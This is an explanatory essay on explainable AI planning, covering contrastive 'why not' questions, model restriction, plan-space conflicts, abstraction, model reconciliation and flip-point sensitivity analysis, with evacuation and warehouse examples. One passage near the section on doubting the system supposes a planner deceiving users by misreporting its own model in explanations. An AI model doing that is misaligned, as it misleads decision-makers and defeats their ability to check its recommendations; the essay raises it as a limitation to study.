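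Another user might ask why Tom does not pick up the second pallet. The planner then returns the same 23.5-minute plan. The two questions need different answers, but each user sees the same pair of plans and has to work out which of the highlighted differences matters.

A planner can also satisfy the constraint without doing what the user had in mind. When a user asks why Tom does not prepare shelf 4, the planner adds a detour to prepare that shelf, never uses it, and leaves the rest of the plan much the same. In an evacuation, it might send an empty bus down the road and still fly everyone out. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stronger compilation that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal. This produced a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again, which they acknowledge is still redundant.

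### How long an answer takes

An answer is of little use in a briefing if it takes much longer to produce than the original plan did. To measure the delay, Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 benchmark problems, which involved scheduling a space station crew, moving crates and running lifts. For each problem, the median extra time to find a first plan was under four seconds. Individual questions varied far more, with one adding 117 seconds and another saving 245. A question can save time because the constraint it adds can rule out parts of the search that lead nowhere.

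These medians leave out 86 questions, about one in ten, for which the planner found no plan within the limit of three minutes (six for one hard problem). Thirty of the 86 required a plan without a particular action, the most common type of question among the volunteers. In another test, the researchers added up to 12 constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. After the last constraint, the planner still solved 20 of them within five minutes. Waiting times therefore look acceptable for problems of this size, but a minister should expect some questions to go unanswered.

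### What every plan with the foil has in common

A single alternative plan may differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the question. For example, the new plan might use another assembly point only because the planner tried that one first. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, make this objection and propose reporting what all plans containing the foil have in common.

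A plan property is anything that is either true or false of a plan, such as "uses the road" or "finishes by nightfall". Property *p* entails property *q* if every possible plan with *p* also has *q*. In set terms, *M*(*p*) is a subset of *M*(*q*), where *M*(*p*) is the set of possible plans with property *p*. Entailment depends on which plans are possible, so it can hold between properties that have no logical connection.

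Their method applies when the planner cannot achieve everything the user wants. Every plan must achieve the hard goals, but the user may give up soft ones. In the evacuation, getting the citizens to the base is a hard goal. Suppose the soft goals are to use the road, to have everyone out by nightfall and to keep the platoon at the hospital. No plan in the table achieves all three, but for each pair, some plan achieves both. The three goals therefore form a minimal conflict, a set that no plan can achieve in full but that becomes achievable if any one goal is removed.

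Each minimal conflict provides answers to several questions. If the minister asks "why not the road?", the answer is that every plan that uses the road either misses nightfall or takes the platoon away from the hospital. If there were no platoon in the city, the table would not include the escorted convoy, and the answer would simply be that every plan that uses the road misses nightfall. With model restriction, the minister would have seen only the escorted convoy and might have concluded that going by road always means leaving the hospital unguarded.

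Eifler and colleagues give a similar example with two trucks, three packages and limited fuel. A user asks why the plan does not avoid a road with heavy traffic, and the answer is that a single truck could not deliver all the packages without that road. The user may decide that avoiding the road is worth using two trucks.

These answers take a lot of computation because they are claims about every plan. One way to find the conflicts is to start with all the soft goals, use a planner to check whether one plan can achieve them all, and remove goals one at a time until one can. With *n* soft goals there are 2ⁿ sets, so 10 goals give 1,024 sets and 20 give more than a million, although the search can usually skip many of them. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues found ways to obtain all the conflicts from a single exploration of the possible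 situations. On benchmark tasks with a fairly generous budget, this raised the number they could analyse completely from 522 to 745 out of 1,517. They also extended the method to properties of how a plan unfolds over time.

There are often few enough conflicts to read, but in one benchmark domain they averaged more than 780 per task under the tightest budget. Answering one question at a time shortens the list, since only conflicts involving the foil matter. The tool in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) narrows the list further for users who add requirements step by step. When a new requirement makes the problem unsolvable, the tool selects the conflicts that include something the user has just added.

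### When the foil turns out to be better

If a planner always found the best plan, no foil could ever beat its recommendation. Restriction only removes plans, so the lowest cost in the restricted model cannot be less than the lowest cost in the original:

cost\*(Π × φ) ≥ cost\*(Π)

Real planners often settle for a good plan because finding the best one takes too long. In the tests by Krarup and colleagues, many of the questions about harder problems led to better plans than the original, even though the questions were random. The largest improvement shortened a plan of 256 time units by about 85, or a third.

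If this happened with the convoy, the only accurate answer to "why the airlift rather than the convoy?" would be that the planner had not found the better convoy plan. That would explain the recommendation but give no reason to follow it. The minister would still have gained something, since the new plan is valid in the original model and the staff can adopt it.

A foil that does worse is weaker evidence, because the planner may have found a poor version of it, just as a staff can produce a poor convoy plan when it has already settled on flying. This is more likely with the compilation for the question "why this action at this point, rather than that one?", in which the planner keeps the original plan up to that point, substitutes the other action and replans from there. The early steps were preparation for the original action and may be wasteful for the new one, as taking everyone to the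 airfield would be if they then went by road. This type of question produced the largest deterioration in the tests, adding 2,541 time units to a plan of 2,880.

More searching can make the comparison fairer. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes a tool that repeatedly searches for a better version of the foil. Each time, it builds a new model with a different limit and runs the planner again, halving the range in which the best achievable value could lie. The tool can still find only the best plan that the particular planner can produce.

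### When no plan contains the foil

Sometimes the foil is impossible, and the answer explains why. In the warehouse, a user asks why Tom prepares shelf 6 instead of picking up the pallet there. If Tom picked it up, both robots would be holding pallets and no shelf would be ready. A robot cannot prepare a shelf while holding a pallet, so neither could ever put its pallet down.

When a planner runs out of time, the result is harder to interpret. Krarup and colleagues had replaced any provably impossible questions in the timing tests, so none of the 86 unanswered questions was provably impossible. For models with numerical quantities such as fuel, no procedure can decide in every case whether a plan exists. A program that reports "there is no way to use the road" after three minutes of searching may be wrong, and the minister might abandon a workable option.

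Sarwar's thesis extends model restriction, with eight types of question, to hybrid systems, in which some things change continuously, such as a vehicle's speed, and others in separate steps, such as a decision to refuel. When the planner finds no plan, he uses bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether any course of events up to a set bound could reach the goal. If none could, no plan exists within that bound, although one might exist beyond it. He also tries to explain the failure by dividing the problem at waypoints that every plan would have to pass and analysing the parts.

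The approach through shared properties gives an uninformative answer if no plan uses the road. *M*(*p*) is then empty, and because an empty set is a subset of every set, "uses the road" would entail both "finishes by nightfall" and "misses nightfall". To get an informative answer, an analyst could turn some of the hard goals into soft ones and look for the smallest set of them that conflicts with using the road.

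### When the question does not fit the model

All of these methods work only if the question uses terms in the planning model. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner share the names of all actions, facts and objects. Even then, some simple questions cannot be translated directly. A user might ask why a pallet takes so long to get from shelf 3 to shelf 6, but their compilations cannot restrict the time between two actions. The user can approximate the question with several others, if they can think of them. The problem is worse for a minister who asks "why not the safer route?" when nothing in the model represents safety.

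Language models can do some of the translation. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use them to identify the type of question and translate its subject into a logical formula. A conventional program then works out the conflicts, and a language model puts the answer into ordinary language. In their example, a parent who has planned to take the children to a sports match asks how to find time to cook dinner, and learns that this would mean giving up the match. If the words correspond to nothing in the planning model, the translator should return nothing. In a pilot study, many users with no background in planning had trouble thinking of questions, so the researchers added a component that suggests some.

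A mistranslation is hard to notice because the program correctly answers a different question from the one the user asked. Users could catch some of these errors if the system restated the question as it had interpreted it, and Fouilhé and colleagues mention such a check as a possible improvement. Errors can also occur when the answer is translated back into English, even by experts. One example in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* involves lifts and four passengers, numbered p0 to p3. According to the English answer, transporting p3 would mean transporting nobody else. The list of conflicts shows that this is true of p2, whereas a plan could transport p3 with either p0 or p1. The mistake probably arose because the goals are numbered from one and the passengers from zero.

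### Answers from a record of events

Some programs choose from ready-made plans instead of searching for one. A belief-desire-intention agent has a library of these plans, each with a trigger and a list of conditions, and selects one whose conditions match its current beliefs. For these agents, Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer contrastive questions from the log of what happened, without working out what would have happened under the foil.

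In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it did not get one from the fridge. The method finds the plan that produced the order, then looks in the library for plans that contain the foil. If there are several, it takes the one whose conditions are most like those of the plan the robot used. It lists the conditions that only the foil's plan has, here that there is beer in the fridge. Finally, it searches backwards through the log for the last event that made this condition false, which is when the robot registered that the fridge was empty.

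This kind of answer identifies a specific event, which neither of the planning methods does. A staff officer could learn that the system stopped considering the road at 04:10, when a roadblock was reported, and could then check the report. However, Davies and Esfandiari tried the method on only three small scenarios. In one, the explanation for a self-driving car turning left rather than right was that it had dropped "right" as its choice of route, which is close to circular. It is more useful to know that a traffic report caused this, but the method can trace that cause only if the log records enough about how events are connected.

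The method has a more basic limit, which the paper acknowledges. It explains why the foil was unavailable, but if both plans were available, it cannot always explain why the agent preferred one to the other. In the evacuation, the airfield is usable and the road is open, so no event blocks either plan, and the minister is asking only about preference.

### Knowing that the foil is worse without knowing why

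Model restriction has a similar gap in its output, which can show that the convoy takes four hours longer but not what makes it slower. When Krarup and colleagues tested their program with a second group of volunteers, several wanted the reasoning behind the differences as well as the highlighted lists. The researchers suggest using the two plans' causal structure, meaning which actions make others possible. For Tom's odd last move, this might produce the sentence "Tom has to leave shelf 1 so that Jerry can reach it". Users currently have to work out that reason from two lists of about a dozen actions each.

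Shared properties provide a better reason, because they identify what the minister would have to give up. But the minister can still ask why every plan that uses the road has this drawback. Eifler and colleagues leave that question open and suggest looking for the smallest relaxation of the problem that would remove the conflict. In their delivery example, delivering one of the packages rules out delivering both of the others if there are 13 units of fuel, but not if there are 16. The equivalent in the evacuation would be a shorter way round. If the convoy could make the unescorted trip in ten hours instead of 14, it would arrive by nightfall and the platoon could stay at the hospital.

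## Finding the assumption that makes the difference

A program can find out what makes the convoy slower by looking for a difference-making assumption, an element of the planning model whose removal makes the chosen plan and the foil equally good. It could be a rule, a deadline, a travel time or a fact about the starting situation. Once the minister knows the assumption, the staff can check whether it is true and whether anyone can change it.

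### Deleting parts of the model until the gap closes

Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, search for such assumptions by abstraction, which here means deleting a detail from the planning model. They took the idea from Lipton's Difference Condition. Abstraction is the reverse of model restriction because it keeps every old plan valid and may make new ones possible. The cost of the best plan can therefore fall but cannot rise.

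The method starts from two plans, the planner's own and the best one it can find that contains the foil. It then has four steps:

1. Choose an element of the model, such as a condition for an action, the time an action takes or an event that happens at a set time.
2. Delete it from both the original model and the restricted one.
3. Run the planner on both models again.
4. If the two new plans cost the same, or nearly so, report the element as a cause of the original gap. Otherwise try the next element, then pairs of elements, and so on.

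*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks why a delivery plan uses truck 1 instead of truck 2. Planning again with truck 2 produces a slower delivery. "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" is true, but only describes the difference. The cause is that truck 2 exceeds the weight limit on a bridge. Without the limit, both trucks could cross and the deliveries would take equally long.

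Two formulas measure how well a deletion explains a gap. Let *C* be the cost of the chosen plan and *F* the cost of the plan with the foil. After the deletion, the best plan in the original model costs *C′* and the best plan with the foil costs *F′*.

Degree of convergence = 1 − |*C′* − *F′*| / |*C* − *F*|

Degree of perturbation = |*C* − *C′*| / *C*

Convergence is 1 if the deletion closes the whole gap and 0 if it closes none of it. Perturbation is 0 if the deletion doesn't change the cost of the original problem's best plan. If no plan contains the foil, the method sets the gap to a very large number so that the formulas still work.

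The paper gives no times for the two trucks, so suppose each needs a five-minute safety check. Truck 1 then drives for 25 minutes across the bridge. Truck 2 drives for 45 minutes on the longer route, and eight of those minutes are due to roadworks.

| Deletion | *C′* (minutes) | *F′* (minutes) | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | – | – |
| Weight limit | 30 | 30 | 1 − 0/20 = 1 | 0/30 = 0 |
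| Roadworks | 30 | 42 | 1 − 12/20 = 0.4 | 0/30 = 0 |
| Safety check | 25 | 45 | 1 − 20/20 = 0 | 5/30 = 0.17 |
| All driving time | 5 | 5 | 1 − 0/20 = 1 | 25/30 = 0.83 |

The weight limit explains the whole gap between the two trucks, and the roadworks explain part of it. The safety check doesn't contribute to the gap because it delays both trucks equally.

In the evacuation, suppose the minister asks "why not send them by road and leave the platoon at the hospital?" The airlift takes four hours and the convoy without an escort takes 14. Deleting the rule that a convoy on the direct road needs an escort cuts the convoy's time to eight hours. Convergence is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 and perturbation is 0, so the rule accounts for six of the ten hours between the two options. The other four remain because the direct road is slower than flying. Finding how much faster the road would have to be is a different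 calculation, because it involves varying a number instead of deleting it.

### Why closing the gap is not enough

Deleting all driving time also closes the gap between the trucks, but "truck 2 is slower because driving takes time" is a poor explanation because it would apply equally well to any two trucks on any two routes. The deletion removes most of the original plan along with the gap, so the user learns nothing specific about truck 2.

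Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, make the same point with an electric truck and a petrol truck. The petrol plan is worse because of its emissions. Giving both trucks the same emissions closes the gap in quality, and so does removing the need to drive anywhere, but the user learns what is wrong with the petrol truck only from the first change. Among deletions that close a gap equally well, they therefore prefer the one with the lowest perturbation.

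Low perturbation does not guarantee a sensible answer either. One test in the 2024 paper has a refrigerated truck, an ordinary truck, and meat that spoils after 22 minutes unless it is kept cold. The refrigerated truck can deliver cereals first and meat second, which takes 25 minutes. The ordinary truck has to deliver the meat first, which takes 35. Krarup and colleagues tried 585 combinations of deletions. Of these, 489 closed the gap, but only eight were optimal by their criteria, which favour few deletions and an unchanged original cost. The first of the eight deleted the fact that records which truck the food is in. The refrigerated truck could then stay at the depot and still keep the meat fresh while the ordinary truck delivered it. Another deleted the 22-minute limit, which is much closer to what a person would say. The formulas rate the two equally because they depend only on cost.

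The preference for low perturbation also makes it harder to find a flip condition, a change under which the system would recommend something else. Suppose truck 2 would need only 28 minutes if it could use the bridge. Deleting the weight limit would then reverse the recommendation. But it would also shorten the best plan from 30 minutes to 28, a perturbation of 2/30, so the method would rank the weight limit below any assumption whose removal produced an exact tie. A minister who wants to know what would reverse the choice therefore needs to see the perturbing deletions too, although many of them, like abolishing driving, will be useless.

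The search is also slow, because the planner has to run again for every deletion. In the 2024 tests, finding the first deletion that closed the gap took between 20 seconds and almost three hours. The method in the later paper on efficiency skips redundant combinations and tries promising deletions first. Its fastest version averaged 218 seconds, compared with 323 seconds for a search without that guidance.

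### How people explain the same kind of gap

In their 2026 study of human explanations, Krarup and colleagues tested whether people also explain gaps between plans by citing elements whose removal would close them. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 57 from English-speaking countries through a website for research volunteers. Participants' occupations included software engineer, carer and therapist. Each participant worked on four problems, which involved delivering food, photographing planets and stars from a satellite, building houses, and collecting samples with a rover. After seeing the best plan for a problem, participants considered two constraints that each ruled it out. Five of the eight constraints led to a worse plan, which participants also saw, and three made the problem impossible. Participants then explained why the new plan was worse or why the problem had become impossible.

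This produced 160 explanations, each between 7 and 88 words long. Two coders classified 123 of them as causal and 37 as descriptive, agreeing on 89 per cent and settling the rest by discussion. The coders also identified the model elements that each explanation cited. They found 265 in total, with at least one in 151 of the explanations. The researchers then deleted each element and measured the effect.

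| Effect of the deletion | Number of cited elements |
|---|---|
| Closes the gap and leaves the original plan's quality unchanged | 127 |
| Closes the gap but changes the original plan's quality | 32 |
| Closes part of the gap | 58 |
| Does not reduce the gap | 48 |

Of the 265 elements, 159 (60 per cent) closed the gap completely, and 79.9 per cent of those left the original plan's quality unchanged. The bridge's weight limit was a partial cause. Sixteen explanations cited it as the reason a large, unrefrigerated truck could not make the deliveries. Without the limit, the truck could have made them but would still have had to rush the meat to the butcher first.

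The 48 elements that made no difference show that a plausible explanation can be wrong. In the satellite problem, many participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. But the satellite can do both while it is busy with something else, so they add no time. Running the planner again exposes this mistake, which a system that aimed only to sound like a person might repeat.

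The researchers had expected people to rely on a single element, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did so. The other 80 cited two to five, and the split was not significantly different from even (p = 0.26). The researchers still recommend minimal explanations, and their paper on efficiency cites the study as evidence that people tend to use few elements. The data give this little support, and a minister may reasonably want two or three reasons.

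Twenty participants are enough for an exploratory study of the kinds of reason people give, and the researchers report that no new kinds were appearing by the end. The sample is too small to show how often staff officers or ministers would give each kind. The statistical tests treat the explanations as independent, although each participant wrote eight, and compare every result with an arbitrary baseline of 50 per cent. The finding that 94 per cent of explanations contained an abstraction was nearly inevitable, because mentioning almost any relevant feature of the problem counted as one.

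The published counts are not fully consistent. The paper's itemised list has 144 elements, not 127, in the group that closed the gap and left the original plan's quality unchanged, and its breakdown by explanation adds up to 276 elements, not 265. These discrepancies do not affect the finding that most explanations were causal. But the study concerns the explanations people write, and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be satisfied with similar ones from a system.

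### Correcting what the user believes

Model reconciliation, unlike abstraction, takes into account what the person asking already believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that a plan needs explaining when it is not the best plan in the person's own model of the problem. The system then explains the plan by finding the smallest set of corrections to that model that makes the plan the best one.

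If *H* is the person's model and π is the system's plan, the explanation is the smallest set of corrections *E* for which

cost(π, *H* + *E*) = cost\*(*H* + *E*)

where cost\* is the cost of the best plan in the corrected model. Every correction must agree with the system's own model.

In one example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot tuck in its arm and thinks the step is pointless. Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan look best to them.

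This explanation may not remain sufficient, because tucking in the arm also lowers the robot's body, and the person has not been told this. If the person later learns that moving requires a crouch, the plan will look wrong again because it seems to leave out the crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a monotonic explanation as one that no further correction can undo. Here it consists of two facts, that moving requires a crouch and that tucking in the arm produces one.

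Suppose the minister in the evacuation believes the convoy would take three hours and need no escort. Correcting the travel time to eight hours is enough to make the four-hour airlift look best, so the smallest explanation does not mention the escort. Chakraborti and colleagues consider such omissions useful, and compare them to a doctor telling a patient less than they would tell a colleague. But an explanation that is sufficient for one decision can leave a mistake in place for the next. If the airfield closes the next day, the minister may turn to the convoy, still believing that it needs no escort and that the platoon can stay at the hospital.

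There may be more than one smallest set. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently. Finding even one can take a long time. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The method also assumes that the system has the person's model and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the planner can.

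Plain model reconciliation has to make the system's plan beat every alternative in the person's model, including ones the person never considered. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *RADAR-X*, consider only the alternatives the person has in mind. Their minimally contrastive explanation is the smallest set of corrections to the person's model after which none of those plans has a lower cost than the system's. They built it into a decision aid meant for settings such as Navy mission planning and demonstrated it with a fire chief. The chief wants a plan that posts on social media and then addresses the press, and that sends both small and big fire engines. The system's model allows neither combination. One correction about the social media post is enough to rule out the chief's plan, so the explanation doesn't mention the engines.

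When the foil is possible but costs more, the program reports the difference and lets the user insist on the foil or ask for a fuller explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues chose this design because the user may have preferences that are missing from the model. Of the 35 students in their study, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own delivery plan, 20 asked why it had suggested its plan over all others, and three asked for no explanation. Among students who received two corrections one after the other, 83 per cent accepted the plan, compared with 42 per cent of those who received both at once. But the students had chosen which explanation to receive, so the groups may have differed from the start, and accepting a plan does not show that someone understands it.

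A system's model of what a minister believes is rarely certain. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, therefore weight each statement in the person's model by how certain it is. An explanation has to make the conclusion being explained more probable for that person. It may also involve the person giving up a belief that conflicts with the explanation. In one example, accepting an explanation would raise the probability of a conclusion from 0.5 to 1, but the explanation itself has a probability of only 0.09 in the person's model. Dropping one conflicting belief raises the explanation's probability to 0.5. The researchers tested the method's speed on benchmark problems but did not test it on people.

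### When the user has reason to doubt the system

These methods assume that the system's model is correct. Vasileiou and colleagues list this assumption, and they assign probabilities only to the person's beliefs. A sceptical minister has no reason to accept this assumption. The minister might know, for example, that a neighbouring government has privately promised to protect the direct road, so the convoy would not need an escort. If that belief conflicted with the recommendation, the method would treat it as an error to correct.

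Vasileiou and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the explanation comes from the system's perspective, and that the system can reasonably treat its own model as accurate. This is a fair reply if the aim is to explain the recommendation, but it does not justify the recommendation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) supports a better version of the reply, because it describes the person's model as an estimate of the *system's* model. On this reading, the correction is "the system assumes that the direct road requires an escort". The minister can accept this correction and still think the system is wrong about the road.

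Chakraborti and colleagues also let the person negotiate, for instance by having the system's model updated instead of their own. They mention this only briefly, and their algorithms change only the person's model. Even so, a staff could use the output this way without new software. If the smallest correction is a single belief about the road, the staff should check that belief against the evidence to see whether the system or the person is right.

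A third possibility is to leave the user's beliefs alone, as Krarup and colleagues do with model restriction. They accept, however, that the user's model and the system's may differ. The minister can impose a preference, such as keeping the platoon at the hospital, but cannot tell the planner that the road is safe, because constraints only rule plans out. Abstraction allows this, since deleting the escort rule shows what would follow if the minister were right. It still relies partly on the system being right, because the preference for low perturbation rests on the premise that the original model is the most accurate description available.

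None of these replies helps if the system misreports its own model, and a minister who saw only the explanation would not be able to tell. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner could deceive the user if it were free to offer corrections that contradict its model.

### Excuses for goals that no plan can reach

An older method deals with cases in which the planner finds no plan. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) note in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* that the goal may be out of reach, or the task description may be incomplete or incorrect. Their program looks for an excuse, a change to the starting situation that would make the goal achievable. If the airfield, road and port were all closed, one excuse would be "there would be a plan if the road were open".

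An excuse only has to make some plan possible, whereas model reconciliation has to make a particular plan the best one. An excuse also leaves open whether the world or the model needs to change. The staff might send engineers to clear the road, or discover that it reopened this morning and the planner's model is out of date. As with abstraction, some changes would solve the problem without helping anyone, such as supposing that the citizens are already at the safe base, so that the government needs no plan.

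## How far an assumption must move before the recommendation changes

Deleting the escort rule cut the convoy's time by six hours, but the direct road was still four hours slower than flying. Most of a staff's assumptions are numbers, like that four-hour gap, rather than rules that can be deleted. The numbers may be somewhat wrong, and the minister needs to know how wrong they would have to be to change the recommendation.

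A flip condition is a change that would lead the system to recommend something else. It can involve one assumption or several. When the assumption is a number, the flip point is the value at which two options tie and beyond which the recommendation changes. Replacing the scoring rule with a more cautious one can be a flip condition, but it has no flip point because a rule is not a number.

### Advantages that decide nothing

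An advantage is pivotal only if removing it would reverse the choice. The airlift scores 80 points and the convoy 69. If five of the airlift's points come from its greater speed, that speed is not pivotal, because the airlift would still lead by 75 to 69 without them.

The same reasoning gives a formula for staffs that score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, call this weighted sum probably the most widely used method of its kind. If option A scores *a*ₖ on criterion *k*, option B scores *b*ₖ and the weight is *w*ₖ, A's lead is

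*L* = Σ *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)

Changing one weight by δ changes the lead by δ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ). The two options tie when this exactly cancels *L*, so

δ = *L* / (*b*ₖ − *a*ₖ)

If B is better on the criterion, δ is positive and the weight must rise. If A is better, the weight must fall, and if the required fall exceeds the weight itself, no permissible change to that weight will produce a tie. Triantaphyllou and Sánchez (1997) built a general method on such calculations in *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods*. In their method, the critical criterion is the one whose weight needs the smallest change.

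In an example from Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues, the best option scores 22.00 and the runner-up 21.50. Applied to their figures with *L* = 0.5, the formula gives the following changes.

| Criterion | Weight | Best option's score | Runner-up's score | Change in weight that gives a tie | As a share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 10 | 25 | +0.033 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 30 | 20 | −0.050 | 33% |
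| 3 | 0.40 | 20 | 15 | −0.100 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 30 | 30 | None | – |

These are the changes before renormalising the weights. Raising the first weight to 0.233 makes the weights add up to 1.033. Dividing them all by 1.033 brings the sum back to 1 and the first weight to 0.226. This also divides every option's total by 1.033, so the tie remains.

A flip point means little unless it is compared with the likely error in the assumption. BPMSG's *Sensitivity Analysis in AHP*, a tutorial on a method that derives weights from paired comparisons, uses the example of choosing a house. The neighbourhood has a weight of 18.8 per cent, which would have to fall by eight percentage points before House B overtook House A. The uncertainty in that weight is less than 1.5 points either way, so the tutorial calls the choice stable.

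### The airlift's flip points against the convoy

An expected score is also a weighted sum, with probabilities as the weights. The probabilities for one option must add up to 1, though, so raising the chance of success automatically lowers the chance of failure. It is simplest to write out both scores in full:

airlift = 100*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 100*p*

convoy = 90*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 70*q*

The two options tie when 100*p* = 20 + 70*q*. If the road's chances (*q*) stay at 0.7, the road scores 69, so the airlift loses if *p* falls below 0.69. If the airfield's chances (*p*) stay at 0.8, the airlift scores 80, so it loses if *q* rises above 60/70, or about 0.857. Each of the four scores also has a value at which the recommendation changes.

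| Assumption | Value used | Flip point | The convoy wins if the true value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield stays usable (*p*) | 0.8 | 0.69 | Lower |
| Road is open (*q*) | 0.7 | 0.857 | Higher |
| Airlift's score if the airfield is usable | 100 | 86.25 | Lower |
| Airlift's score if it is not | 0 | −55 | Lower |
| Convoy's score if the road is open | 90 | 105.7 | Higher |
| Convoy's score if it is blocked | 20 | 56.7 | Higher |

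The flip point in each row holds only if the other assumptions stay the same and the convoy is the only alternative, because sealift has its own flip points.

Unlike the first two figures, −55 concerns a value judgement. Intelligence officers can look for evidence about the airfield or the road, but no evidence will show how bad a failed airlift would be compared with a blocked convoy. The minister is better placed to judge that than the staff. The number is hard to judge on its own, but it can be compared with the other scores. A blocked convoy scores 70 points less than a successful one, and a failed airlift at −55 would score 75 points less than a blocked convoy. So the staff can ask the minister whether going from a blocked convoy to a failed airlift would be a bigger loss than going from a successful convoy to a blocked one. A minister who answers with a clear yes should prefer the convoy,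 even if every forecast in the table is right.

The table also has a serious gap because it changes only one assumption at a time. Suppose the airfield's chances (*p*) are really 0.75 and the road's (*q*) are 0.79. Neither value reaches its flip point, so the airlift would still win if only one of them changed, by 75 to 69 for the airfield or 80 to 75.3 for the road. If both change, the convoy wins by 75.3 to 75. The airlift's lead is 100*p* − 70*q* − 20, so the fall in *p* reduces it by 5 points and the rise in *q* by another 6.3, which together slightly exceed the original lead of 11.

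A staff that tested its assumptions one at a time would have judged both estimates safe, yet this kind of test is standard. Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues say that the 1997 method examines changes to one weight or one score at a time.

### When both estimates depend on the same enemy

The airfield and the road are in the same war, so whatever changes one estimate will probably change the other. This affects which combinations of *p* and *q* could occur, but not the original scores, because the airlift's score depends only on *p* and the convoy's only on *q*.

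Two accounts of the enemy fit the staff's figures equally well. In one, there is a 40 per cent chance that the enemy attacks the whole area, which would endanger both routes. In the other, the enemy has enough artillery for only one target, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it chooses the airfield.

| What the enemy does | Chance | Airfield usable | Road open | Airlift | Convoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
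| *General attack:* attacks | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 48 |
| *General attack:* holds back | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 100 | 83 |
| *One target:* shells the airfield | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50 | 90 |
| *One target:* shells the road | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 55 |

Both accounts average out to *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7, with scores of 80 and 69, but their flip points are very different. If the danger is a general attack, the airlift scores higher than the convoy whether or not the attack comes, so no estimate of the attack's likelihood can reverse their order. If the attack became 62 per cent likely, the airfield's chances would fall to 0.69, but the road's would also fall, to 0.59, and the convoy's score would drop to 61.3.

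If the enemy must choose one target, the convoy becomes the preferred option once the probability that the enemy chooses the airfield exceeds 0.53, which is not far from 0.4. At that point *p* is about 0.735 and *q* about 0.765, and neither has reached the flip point in the earlier table.

The staff should therefore give the minister a flip point for what the enemy does. "The airlift loses if the airfield's chances fall below 0.69" is a poor substitute. The staff can't calculate a flip point for a quantity missing from its model, even if the recommendation depends heavily on it, so the model must include the enemy's actions.

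### Valid, minimal and by what measure

A stated flip condition is useful if it is valid and minimal. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms for explanations that describe a change to a program's input. An explanation is valid if making that change alters the output in a fresh run of the program. It is minimal if no smaller change would have altered the output. Mayne and colleagues trace the preference for small changes to David Lewis's work on counterfactuals and to a 2017 paper by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, which proposed explaining automated decisions by the nearest change that would have led to a different outcome.

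The statement "The airlift would lose if the airfield's chances fell to 0.3" is valid but far from minimal. It could reassure a minister who thinks 0.6 is realistic, although the airlift would already lose at 0.6. Mayne and colleagues measure this fault by excess distance, which is the size of the stated change minus the size of the smallest change that would reverse the choice. Here it is 0.5 − 0.11 = 0.39. If the statement gave 0.72 instead of 0.3, it would not be valid, because the airlift would still win by 72 to 69, and it might frighten the minister into abandoning a sound choice.

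This calculation was easy because only one number changed. When several can change, which combined change is smallest depends on how one measures size. The table shows the nearest tie between the airlift and the convoy under three reasonable measures when only *p* and *q* may change.

| Measure of size | Nearest tie |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | *p* = 0.69, *q* unchanged |
| Straight-line distance on a graph of *p* and *q* | *p* = 0.726, *q* = 0.752 |
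| Largest single change | *p* = 0.735, *q* = 0.765 |

Minimising the sum of the changes tends to alter only the assumption with more effect per unit, while minimising either of the other two measures spreads the change over both. If a system reports "the smallest change" without naming its measure, it has chosen between these results for the minister without saying so.

Comparing a change in probability with a change in score is harder still, because 0.11 of probability and 55 points have no common unit. Percentages put both changes on one scale, and *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which ranks 85 retired American coal sites as places for fusion plants, uses them for all 3,570 pairs of sites. But percentages can alter which change ranks as smaller. In the earlier table of weights, the second criterion needs a smaller absolute change than the third (0.05 against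 0.10) but a larger percentage change (33% against 25%). A percentage change is also undefined when the starting value is zero, as it is for a failed airlift.

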